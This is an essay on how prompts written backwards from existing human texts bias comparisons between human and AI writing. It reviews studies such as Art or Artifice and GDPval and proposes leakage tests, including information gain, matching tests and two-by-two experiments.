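How well a text fits the prompt matters only if judges see the prompt, but selection can produce a large gap even if they don't. Suppose the scores in a writing contest are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 entries will average about 85. A new writer or a model as good as the typical entrant will average 60, so the reference gap is −25 before the prompt has had any effect. The winner's lead would be smaller if the contest's judges scored entries imprecisely, since some winners would have been lucky.

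Receiving the idea would help the new writer as well as the model, so it mainly affects the reference gap. It also affects the same-prompt gap if it helps models more than it helps people, which is plausible if models are worse at thinking of ideas.

Evaluators have good reason to match the length of the model's story to the human's, because judges often prefer longer texts. But the human author could stop when the story was finished, and a model that has to add 500 words to a finished story may make it worse.

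### Twelve *New Yorker* stories

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, compared stories from *The New Yorker* with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Those models are now of historical interest, but the design is a clear example of a reported gap without a same-prompt baseline. It worked like this:

1. The researchers chose 12 stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words by different authors, including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.
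2. GPT-4 reduced each story to a one-sentence plot, and people checked it.
3. Each model wrote a story of similar length from the plot.
4. The models' stories were often 20% to 50% too short, so the researchers had the models expand them until they were within 200 words of the original. This took up to 20 rounds.
5. Ten experts, who were writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers, read the stories in unlabelled groups of four. Three experts assessed each group, applying 14 yes-or-no tests to every story.

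The table gives the percentage of assessments in which a story passed, for all 14 tests together and for four of them.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests | 8.7 | 27.9 | 30.0 | 84.7 |
| Narrative pacing | 8.3 | 52.8 | 61.1 | 94.4 |
| Natural and earned ending | 8.3 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 91.7 |
| Original theme and content | 0 | 19.4 | 11.1 | 75.0 |
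| Meaning below the surface | 2.8 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |

The best model's reported score was 30.0, which is 54.7 points below the original stories' 84.7. Nobody wrote new human stories from the plots, so the study can't show how much of this gap comes from writing to a derived plot and how much from the writer being a model. Chakrabarty and colleagues considered adding amateur writers but decided against it. They would have needed 12, since each original had a different author, and they saw no clear way to define an amateur. They also worried that crowd workers would use language models to write the stories, and the extra stories would have made the evaluation more expensive.

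The reference gap is probably negative. The researchers treated publication in the magazine as a sign of expertise, so they compared each model's story with one that had already passed a demanding selection. The published writers had also developed their own ideas, while a new writer would have had to write a story from a single sentence. But for the gap to explain the whole result, new writers would have had to pass only about 30% of the tests. That seems very unlikely for professionals, but it is less clear for amateurs, whose stories have little subtext at best, according to one of the experts.

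The criteria may have helped the original stories too. Eight other writing experts proposed the measures behind the tests and refined them after reading a sample story from *The New Yorker*. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's background was in "highbrow" literary fiction and that the tests may undervalue other traditions. The magazine's writers never saw the tests, but they were already writing the kind of story that scores well on them.

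Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for supplying the plot. Earlier research had found that models were poor at devising original plots, and a shared plot lets judges assess the writing separately from the storyline. Supplying the plot makes sense for testing how well a model can develop someone else's idea, but the results then provide little evidence of how well it can come up with its own.

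The plots don't seem to have helped much, though. The models failed the test of original theme and content at least 80% of the time, even though the stories that supplied their plots passed it 75% of the time. Whatever the experts found original was either missing from the one-sentence summary or lost in the retelling. One expert noticed that some stories raced through time after the first scene, "probably once it was loose from the parameters it had been fed".

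Forced length is a more serious concern. The experts complained that the models' stories fell into repetitive patterns and that some went on well past the climax. One would expect these faults from repeatedly expanding a story that already had an ending, but they are also common in older models' writing. Because the experts did not assess the shorter drafts, the study can't show how much the expansion contributed.

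In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reused the plots in a set of eight creativity tasks, which they gave to 17 models and scored with automatic judges. One prompt asks for a "New Yorker-style story" of at least 2,000 words about a woman's disorienting night in a maternity ward. The stories in the 2023 study averaged about 1,400 words, so the length requirement no longer comes from the original.

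Ranking models against each other avoids the reference gap. If two models answer the same prompt, subtracting one model's reported gap from the other's cancels the original's score. The ranking still applies only to writing from a supplied plot and does not measure how well a model invents plots.

### Professional work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar comparison to professional work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable made by an experienced professional, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For the 220 public tasks, other professionals in the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and models. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

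The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. Individual judgements were noisy. Two experts who graded the same output agreed 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts regrade GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured the model.

#### Which came first?

GDPval's prompts are derived in the strict sense only if the deliverables came first, and the published accounts leave it unclear whether they did. Patwardhan and colleagues write that each task is "based on actual work product", which suggests that the professionals started from work they had already done. One reviewer said that the wholesale trade tasks came from real tasks with real data. But Gizmodo reported that the experts designed the tasks and created an example of how each should be done, which would fit the prompts coming first. Both accounts could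 be true if an expert turned an old project into a request and then made a clean version of the deliverable.

In GDPval, the same expert apparently wrote the request and made the deliverable, whichever came first. A manager who asks for a sales forecast hasn't made it yet, but the GDPval expert had either already made it or was about to, and could decide what the request should say. The requests also went through at least three rounds of human review and revision, so their final wording could have come after the deliverable even if the first draft came before it.

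To guard against missing information, GDPval required one reviewer from the same occupation to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the context provided. Graders later rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. Having a colleague actually do the task would have been a stronger check. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, an engineer wrote a solution from each set of revised instructions. An equivalent step in GDPval would have produced a human baseline from the same prompts the models received.

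#### Losing on instructions

The four models that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed most often lost to the human because they did not fully follow the instructions, except for GPT-5, which lost mainly because of formatting.

Part of this could come from the design, because an expert who writes both the request and the deliverable knows what every instruction means, so the two are likely to agree. A second expert with only the request might also misread some instructions. But ambiguity doesn't explain all the models' failures. Gemini and Grok often failed to supply a promised file, didn't use the reference data or used the wrong format, which a competent professional would rarely do. A second expert's deliverable would show how many of the remaining failures came from ambiguous requests.

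The models also had an advantage, because the researchers could study the models' losses and adjust the prompt. Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, so the researchers wrote general instructions that told it, among other things, to turn its documents into images and check every page. This raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The human experts had already finished their deliverables and could not revise them in response to the graders' complaints.

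The human experts were also highly selected. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks, and the experts had 14 years' experience on average. Patwardhan and colleagues accurately describe their result as a comparison with industry experts. Typical workers might have done less well on the same requests, so 47.6% should not be read as the rate at which the model matched them.

#### Shorter requests

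Patwardhan and colleagues also wrote shorter versions of the requests, which were 42% as long as the originals on average. These versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context.

Some of the missing details, such as the required format, are specification information that a manager could give. Advice on how to approach the problem is closer to solution information, since it may come from someone who has already done the work. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show which mattered more. It also used an earlier version of the task set, so its win rates aren't comparable with the main results.

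The shorter requests widened the reported gap but may not have widened the same-prompt gap. The experiment tested only GPT-5 on them, and a new expert would probably also have done worse without the missing details. In an office, that expert could have asked a colleague for them, but the one-shot format doesn't allow questions.

#### Later results

The 47.6% figure dates from September 2025 and is not a guide to current models. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and ranks models with Elo scores based on comparisons between them. An early 2026 ranking on LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA* page listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 first with 1,633 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,606. Under the usual Elo formula, a 27-point lead means that the first model should win about 54% of comparisons with the second. The scores don't measure how often either model would beat a human expert.

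Much stronger models have since been tested on GDPval. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. These figures measure effort rather than the quality of the outputs. As with *CreativityPrism*, comparing models with each other removes the reference gap, but also the comparison with people that GDPval was built to make.

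### Writers and models with the same specification

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave people and models the same derived prompts. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US master of fine arts programmes, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author. They earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task.

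The study therefore measures the same-prompt gap directly. Readers compared the quality of a new human passage and a model's, without seeing the original. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) explain in a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, that they left out the originals because participants could find them online, and anyone who had read one would be biased towards it. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the reference gap is unknown.

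#### How the specifications were made

Each prompt contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in the original passage. Five doctoral students in English literature helped develop the prompts by choosing the sample passages and writing the style descriptions.

The descriptions of the content were very detailed. One prompt asks for 250 words in the style of Ottessa Moshfegh and uses about 190 words to describe the content. It includes a phone call from a gym, a honeymoon in Barbados, the purchase of a video recorder on 11 September 2001 and a woman leaping from the North Tower, for whom the narrator feels "unsettling admiration". This level of detail is much closer to the outline of the cellar post than to the one-sentence plots in the *New Yorker* study.

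Even at this length, a description can change the tone. In one example, a model extracting content from a passage by Annie Ernaux changed her opening statement that her father "tried to kill" her mother to "attempted to harm". A writer working only from that description would start with a weaker sentence than Ernaux's, and a comparison with the original would penalise the writer for it. Comparing two texts that were both written from the description would avoid this.

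#### Results before and after fine-tuning

In a second experiment, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They split the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained each copy to write the passages from their descriptions, a method called instruction backtranslation. They left the test passages out of the training data.

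Two groups of readers, the 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers, compared the passages without knowing their source. The writers never judged their own work. The table gives the odds ratios, which are above 1 when readers favoured the AI text, and the corresponding share of choices for the AI text.

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
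|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI text about three times as often as the human text, not eight times. If 74% of choices go to the AI text, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or 2.85, and the human text's odds are 0.26/0.74, or 0.35. The study's odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or about 8.1. The shares for the fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, and those for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.

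With ordinary prompting, the trained writers clearly preferred the human texts, while the general readers slightly preferred the models' texts. The general readers also disagreed with each other far more. Their agreement score on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' texts, although the trained writers' preference on quality was modest.

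#### Advantages that remained

A shared prompt removed some of the asymmetries. The human writers and the models received the same idea and target length. The prompt was not derived from either side's text, so neither was guaranteed to fit it, and no one had picked the human passages from a larger pool. Most of the remaining differences favoured the fine-tuned models.

Those models had trained on this same kind of task, using an author's complete works, such as two books by Tony Tulathimutte or 22 by Haruki Murakami, with each passage matched to a description like the ones in the test. Chakrabarty and Dhillon calculate that fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens per author as the prompt did. The human writers had the 20 sample passages and whatever they had already read. Some of the models' improvement surely came from learning the author's style, but some may have come from practice at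 turning such descriptions into prose. Fine-tuning on the books without descriptions, or testing the models on a request in a different form, would help separate the two.

The researchers also corrected the fine-tuned models' mistakes. In the rare cases where a passage left out some of the required content or copied the original word for word, they generated another. They then had GPT-4o fix errors in grammar and spelling, awkward sentences and logical inconsistencies. The writers could revise for as long as they liked, but they don't appear to have had an editor. The clean-up could easily have affected judgements of which text was better written, and the trained readers' preference of 58% to 42% is narrow enough for that to matter.

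GPT-4o's original training data may have included the same books, so a passage left out of the fine-tuning data wasn't necessarily new to the model. The final texts had little word-for-word overlap with the originals, which rules out simple copying, but the model could still have memorized how a passage develops or an unusual image from it.

Another limit is that the 90 pairs contain only 30 AI texts, because each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which readers compared with all three human passages for that author. The results were consistent across authors, however. For 28 of the 30 authors, the two groups of readers combined preferred the AI text on quality in more than half the comparisons.

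The study is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can write a short passage to a detailed specification at least as well as talented young writers can. It is much weaker evidence about who would write the better novel, or even the better passage without a specification. Chakrabarty and Dhillon themselves note that such short excerpts may not reflect plot, character development or structure.

### Stories from three words

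Another way to avoid a reference answer is to write the prompt before anyone writes a story. For *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas asked 60 people and 60 models for stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "petrol", "diesel" and "pump". The instructions also ruled out the obvious storyline for each set of words. The people were UK adults who were not professional writers. The researchers removed unusable stories and those that were much too short or too long, which left 431 stories.

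Two judges with creative writing experience rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. They gave the human stories an average of 3.58 for creativity and the models' stories 2.33, a difference of 1.25 points. Non-experts rated the models' stories 1.19 points higher than the human ones, and three language models that also served as judges rated them 1.85 points higher.

There is no reference gap here, because there is no y*. The result helps interpret the *New Yorker* study because it shows that expert judges could prefer human stories even when the writers were not famous and nobody had selected their best work. The tasks are too different to compare the sizes of the two gaps, and the 60 models included many smaller and weaker ones. The experts also guessed correctly 94% of the time whether a person or a model had written a story, so if they disliked AI writing on principle,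 this could have affected their ratings even though the writers' names were hidden.

The split between experts and non-experts resembles the result for prompted models in the copyrighted-books study, where trained writers preferred the human texts and general readers thought the AI texts slightly better written. Since the split also appears when prompts are written before the answers, derived prompts can't be its only cause. Evaluators have to choose judges carefully however the prompts were made.

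A supplied plot may also conceal a model's tendency to repeat its own ideas. In these stories, the models tended to return to the same themes, such as magical transformations, and used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times. The human stories covered more themes. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed in meaning from the others written from the same words, and this difference was by far the strongest predictor of their ratings. In the *New Yorker* study, each model received 12 plots from 12 different authors, so any such tendency would have been much harder to see.

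Length also affected the ratings. Although people and models had the same length limit, the models wrote longer stories, and non-experts gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. Matching lengths would have removed some of that advantage. Specifying an exact word count in the instructions would match them more cleanly than repeated expansion, if the models could keep to it.

The cue words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump" don't make a natural prompt, because nobody needed a story about them. Five sentences also leave little room for the pacing and subtext that were strengths of the *New Yorker* stories. Writing the prompt before the original answer exists prevents that answer from influencing it, but the evaluator still has to find a prompt that someone would want answered.

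## Measuring and reducing the bias

An evaluator who has only finished texts can't recover the requests that might have come before them. The evaluator can still measure how much the derived prompts reveal about the texts and how far they shift the comparison between human and model.

| Step | What it detects or prevents | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Prompts that make the reference much easier to predict | Seconds of computing per prompt | The scoring model may have memorised the reference |
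| Matching test | Leaked content in any wording | About four hours per reader for 40 prompts | Readers may rely on details a real user would give |
| Levels of detail | Results that depend on how much the prompt says | Extra outputs to judge | Specification and solution information can increase together |
| Two-by-two experiment | Prompts that help models more than people | More than 200 new human texts in the example below | Needs real requests |
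| Limits on the prompt writer | Some leakage before it happens | Discarded or vaguer prompts | Paraphrased solutions can still pass |

### Information gain

Information gain is the increase in the reference's log-probability when a model receives the full derived prompt instead of only the topic:

G = log₂ p(y*|x̂) − log₂ p(y*|t)

Here t is the topic-only prompt, and p comes from a scoring model, which generates no text. The model assigns a probability to each token of the reference given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log probability of the whole reference. Each bit of gain means that the prompt has doubled the reference's probability.

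Suppose the cellar post involved only four choices. The table gives the probability of each of the homeowner's choices, given her earlier ones (the numbers are invented).

| Her choice | Topic only | Summary | Outline | Gain from outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer air as the cause | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 bits |
| A shut window as the remedy | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 bits |
| The foil test | 1/64 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 5 bits |
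| The joke about plum jam | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/4 | 8 bits |
| **Log₂ of the product** | **−23** | **−17** | **−5** | **18 bits** |

The summary makes the post 64 times as probable, a gain of 6 bits. The outline's gain is 18 bits, but 8 come from the joke and only 2 from the cause, which is what someone with a damp cellar needs to know. The total measures how much of the text a prompt gives away, including details that don't help solve the problem. To measure leakage, an evaluator should mark the passages that contain solution information and add up the gain over those passages alone.

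*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2021) used the same subtraction to grade summaries, with no prompt as the baseline. In one example, GPT-2's total for a news article about a whale's record migration was 580 without a summary and 482 after a good one, a gain of 98. A nonsensical sentence made largely of words from the article still produced a gain of 40. Across 1,700 summaries, the gain tended to be higher for longer summaries and for those that copied longer stretches of the article. An evaluator should therefore compare prompts of similar length and include a control, such as the outline of a different post about damp.

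The calculation took Egan and colleagues 13 seconds per summary with the smallest GPT-2 model. In the 1998 exercise that inspired their method, people guessed a document letter by letter, which could take more than three hours. But the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

Developers already use a similar measure on training data. The Instruction-Following Difficulty score, from *From Quantity to Quality* (2023), divides a model's average loss on an answer with the instruction by its loss without it. A ratio above 1 means the instruction didn't help. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) still uses this comparison to measure how difficult training examples are. In a derived test set, an unusually low ratio would be a reason to inspect the prompt.

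### When the scoring model remembers the reference

Memorisation can raise or lower the gain. If the scoring model can recall the cellar post from the topic alone, every probability in the table might already be 1/2. Adding the outline could then produce a gain close to zero, even though the prompt reveals the whole post. If the model recalls the post only when the prompt mentions the plum jam, it may predict the rest from memory, and the gain will include content that the prompt never supplied.

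*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows how strongly a summary can cue a model's memory of a text. Researchers fine-tuned three models to write passages from summaries about half as long, then gave them summaries of passages from other books. One model reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, the overlap between summary and passage barely correlated with the length of the longest verbatim match (all correlations were between -0.09 and 0.09). For models like these, information gain might depend more on what the model has memorized than on how much the prompt revealed.

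The researchers had the opposite problem, because they wanted to measure memory and their prompts might have leaked the book's wording. Their main measure counts every match of five or more words between a model's output and the book, after removing five-word stretches that also appear in the prompt. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that a model can reassemble the book's wording from a summary. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book without repeating five in a row from the prompt.

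*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes a test for chance matches. Outputs written from summaries of unrelated books matched 11.1% of a book's words on average, compared with 35.2% when the summaries came from the book itself and the model had trained on the same author's other books. But this test can't measure how much a book's own summary contributes. Cooper recommends running the procedure on books published after the model's training, which it can't have memorised. The same control works for information gain, where the references should be unpublished or newer than the scoring model. An old open model is therefore useful here, even if it predicts text less well.

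### What an answer reveals about its prompt

Information gain also measures how much an answer reveals about its prompt. By Bayes' rule,

log p(y|x) − log p(y) = log p(x|y) − log p(x)

so if a prompt makes an answer 64 times as probable, the answer makes the prompt 64 times as probable. Both sides must come from the same joint distribution, so two separately trained models would agree only approximately.

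Research on recovering hidden prompts shows how strong the connection between a prompt and a model's output can be. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) found that a model's probabilities for the next token often reveal the text before it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used only the outputs. From 64 outputs per prompt, they recovered prompts with an average similarity in meaning of 96.7 out of 100, though only 21% were identical to the originals. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) needed only five outputs and no training.

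In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict text backwards and used it to recover short prompts from a single response. Its exact-match score was 65% on responses from the model it was trained to invert and 17% on responses from a different model family. The score for similarity in meaning barely changed, from 86 to 84. The 65% may refer to tokens rather than whole prompts, because it is slightly higher than the average token overlap, and an exact-match rate for whole prompts cannot exceed that average.

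These experiments used model-written answers, which often restate the question. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks which of three options is a nonrenewable resource, and all three sample answers contain that phrase. Human-written answers may reveal less about the prompt. The prompts *MURI* reconstructed from human answers reached a BLEU score of 14.4, compared with 56.8 for Zhang and colleagues' method, although *MURI* used no specially trained model.

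Ordinary requests also fit their answers, so a close fit between prompt and answer is not enough to establish leakage. The evaluator needs a baseline from natural requests and human answers in the same genre. A derived set is suspicious if its prompts fit their answers clearly more closely than the baseline requests fit theirs.

### Matching test

People can detect leaks that a count of copied text, such as the λ score, misses. In a matching test, a reader who has never seen the reference gets the derived prompt and writes down the specific claims the answer will probably make. The reader then gets five texts on the same topic and picks the one the prompt came from. A reader given "explain how humid july weather wets a cellar" could name the cause immediately, although that prompt scored close to zero on λ.

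A reader who guessed among five texts would choose correctly about 8 times in 40 on average and would get 13 or more right about 4% of the time, so 13 is a reasonable threshold for one reader. Reading five 300-word posts takes about six minutes, so 40 prompts would take about four hours.

The other four texts need careful selection. If only one text is 300 words long and in the first person, readers can match it to the prompt by format. They might also recognise the post from the £4,000 quote, which a real user would mention. Each reader should therefore mark the words that gave the answer away, and someone who knows the subject should decide whether the asker could have known them. The list of predicted claims can help with this decision, because a reader who predicts the foil test has probably found a fault in the prompt, which isn't true of one who predicts the mould.

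A model could do the matching more cheaply, but it may recognise a published reference from its training, as a person may recognise a famous story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a similar task in reverse, in which a model sees a text it generated and chooses which of three paraphrased prompts produced it.

### Levels of detail

Running the same items with prompts at several levels of detail shows how much the result depends on the prompt. The obvious levels are topic, summary and outline, but each step usually adds detail about both the task and the solution. Evaluators can separate these effects by comparing two summaries of equal length, one with only what the asker knew and one that includes part of the solution.

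| Prompt | Model's average | Gap from the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 52 | −18 |
| Summary with the symptoms, the quote and the intended readers | 60 | −10 |
| Summary with the cause and the remedy | 66 | −4 |
| Outline | 68 | −2 |

An evaluator who reported only the outline result would conclude that the model had nearly matched people. Adding information that any homeowner could supply raises the topic-only score by 8 points. Adding the solution raises it by 14, but most of that gain would not be available to a real user.

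Judges should score all the outputs against one common brief, or see no prompt at all. If they score each output against its own prompt, a post written from the outline has to include details from that outline, such as the jam, to score well, and the scores at different prompt levels measure different things.

Testing for this bias requires changing a prompt's content as well as its wording, because a result can be stable across paraphrases and still depend heavily on a plot they all contain. *Echoes in AI* (2025) measured how rarely a story's plot elements appear in other stories that models generate. Twenty different wordings of the instruction changed the average score very little, with a standard deviation of 1.1. By comparison, human stories scored more than 6 points above one model's.

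### A two-by-two experiment

Varying the detail in a prompt shows that the detail affects the model's score, but not whether it would help a person as much. To find out, evaluators should have both the model and new human writers answer natural and derived prompts for the same items.

An advice forum is a good source of test items. The evaluator picks a question with a good human answer and shows only the answer to the prompt writer, who derives x̂ from it, so each item has both a natural and a derived prompt. Some new writers answer the question and others answer x̂, so nobody sees both. The model answers each in a separate session, without web access. Judges score every answer, including the original, on how well it helps the person who asked the question.

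Suppose the averages are as follows, with 72 for the original answers:

| Prompt | New human writers | Model | Model minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Derived | 63 | 69 | +6 |
| **Derived minus natural** | **+3** | **+11** | **+8** |

People score 3 points higher on derived prompts than on real requests, and the model scores 11 points higher. The 8-point gap between these gains, called the interaction, is the bias that derived prompts add to the comparison. An evaluator with only the derived prompts would report that the model beats people by 6 points, even though it trails them by 2 on real requests. Comparing the model only with the original answers would give a difference of −3 points, which the earlier decomposition splits into +6 and −9.

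A regression produces the same estimate. Let D be 1 for a derived prompt and 0 for a natural one, and let M be 1 for the model and 0 for a person. Then

score = 60 + 3D − 2M + 8DM

The translation parity data gives a real example, with an interaction of 6.6 points in favour of Microsoft's system. But the original and translated sentences came from different articles, whereas this design uses both kinds of prompt for each item.

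To estimate the sample size, suppose scores for different texts on one item vary with a standard deviation of 15. The interaction combines four texts, so its standard deviation per item is √4 × 15 = 30. For an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point interaction at the usual 5% level, the number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 8² ≈ 111

That means 222 new human texts, which would cost $16,650 at $75 a passage, the rate in the copyrighted-books study. Detecting a 4-point interaction would take four times as many. The 15 is a guess that a pilot study should replace. More texts would be needed if each person writes several, because one writer's scores tend to be similar. Writers who secretly use a language model would also make the human and model columns more alike.

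The closest published design is in *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024). The novelist Patricio Pron and GPT-4 each invented 30 film titles, then each wrote 600-word synopses for all 60. Literary experts preferred Pron's work on every measure. GPT-4 scored 57% higher for original style on Pron's titles than on its own, a significant difference. Pron scored 6% higher on GPT-4's titles than on his own. He disliked those titles and said he "tried to take them in completely different directions".

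The source of the prompt made much more difference for the model than for the novelist, even when the prompt was only a title. The titles were written before the answers, so answer leakage can't explain this. But the design can't separate the effect of the titles' quality from any effect of writing to one's own title. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists further limits, including a single human author, a single model and no general readers.

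Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute for this design. In *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), creative writing students and 12 models answered the same prompt, and the results differed substantially from those of the *New Yorker* study, where the models' stories did clearly worse. But the two studies also differed in their writers, prompts and handling of length, so nobody can tell which of these differences affected the results.

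The choice of judges can also change the result, as it did in the three-word story experiment. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that automatic measures of features such as novelty and diversity agreed closely with their expert judges. For advice, the best judges may be people who have the problem, with an expert to check that the advice is right.

### Limits on the prompt writer

An evaluator can also restrict what the prompt writer passes on to keywords, or to the qualities a good answer should have, such as being practical and reassuring. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared methods like these for creating data to train models to propose research ideas from earlier papers. The model that writes the training examples is given notes from a published paper, including criteria that a successful idea should meet. The examples mustn't mention the notes, because the trained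 model won't have them.

They tested six methods and an unprotected baseline on 50 outputs each. The last column shows word overlap with the real paper's idea, measured by ROUGE-L.

| Method | Leakage rate | Criteria met | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 83.6% | 0.147 |
| Present the notes as the model's own expertise | 0% | 100% | 0.193 |
| Keywords only | 0% | 52.2% | 0.164 |
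| Quality attributes only | 4% | 100% | 0.192 |
| Write first, then revise against the notes | 4% (false alarms) | 100% | 0.193 |
| Explore, reflect and refine in stages | 4% (false alarms) | 95.5% | 0.186 |
| Weights for the criteria, without their content | 2% | 70.1% | 0.156 |

The leakage rate is the share of outputs that visibly refer to or quote the notes, for example with "the rubric says". It doesn't measure whether information from the notes reached the output. Presenting the notes as expertise gave the model full access to their content and produced no visible leaks. The resulting outputs met every criterion and overlapped more with the real idea than the unprotected outputs did.

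That is a success for training, but it would be close to the worst outcome for a test, because the solution would get through undetected. Chen and colleagues ranked quality attributes first and keywords last, but an evaluator might prefer keywords, since they seem to have conveyed less. Even keywords probably conveyed a lot, because on a separate benchmark the same model met only about 10% of such criteria without notes, though the papers and setup were different. The 50 outputs covered just 10 problems, so a rate of 0% doesn't rule out occasional leaks.

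Keywords from the cellar post could be "cellar, mould, quote" or "cellar, humidity, window", and the second set nearly reveals the diagnosis. Limiting the keywords to things the asker knew is a better rule. Quality attributes don't reveal the diagnosis, but they don't specify a topic either, so the prompt must include one.

A third option is to reject prompts that copy from the answer, as Richter and colleagues did with their λ threshold. They also told the prompt writer not to copy or rephrase the answer, and used the original query if none of several candidates passed. Without an original query, an evaluator has to use the topic-only prompt or drop the item. Dropping items removes texts that are hard to describe without revealing their content, which may include the most original ones.

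Hiding the solution from the prompt writer is safer than asking them not to reveal it. A prompt writer could see only part of the text, as *TyDi QA*'s annotators did. Someone who saw only the part of the cellar post about the mould and the quote couldn't reveal the diagnosis. This works when a text states its problem before its solution, but many stories and essays don't.

### What to disclose

A paper that uses derived prompts should let readers judge how much the prompts affected the result. It should report:

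- all the prompts, and the references where copyright allows, or enough examples to show the range
- who or what wrote the prompts, the instructions they followed and how much of each reference they saw
- whether the same model also answered the prompts or judged the answers
- whose request each prompt represents, and which details that person could not have known
- how many prompts the evaluators rejected or rewrote, and why
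- when each reference first became public, which decontamination checks the evaluators ran, and whether the model could search the web
- whether the reference also served as a rival or a grading key, and whether judges saw it or the prompt
- the results of any leakage tests, with the name and training date of the scoring model
- scores at more than one level of detail
- how the evaluators chose the references, and who wrote any same-prompt human baseline, with their pay, time limit and tools

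If an evaluation has no such baseline, the abstract should describe the result as a comparison with selected existing texts. If it has the baseline but no natural prompts, the abstract should limit the claim to derived prompts.
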